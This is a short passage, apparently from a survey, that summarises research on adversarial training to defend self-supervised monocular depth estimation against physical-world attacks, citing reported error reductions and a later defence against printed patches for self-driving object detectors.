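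The clearest training result for depth is in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023), but its threat model limits how much of an object's surface the attacker may alter, not how strongly. When the attack covered a tenth of the object, training reduced the average depth error from 6.08 to 0.25 metres, with almost no loss of performance on clean images. Printed patches also fall outside the small-change threat model and have their own defences, such as *AdROD* (2026) for object detectors in self-driving cars.
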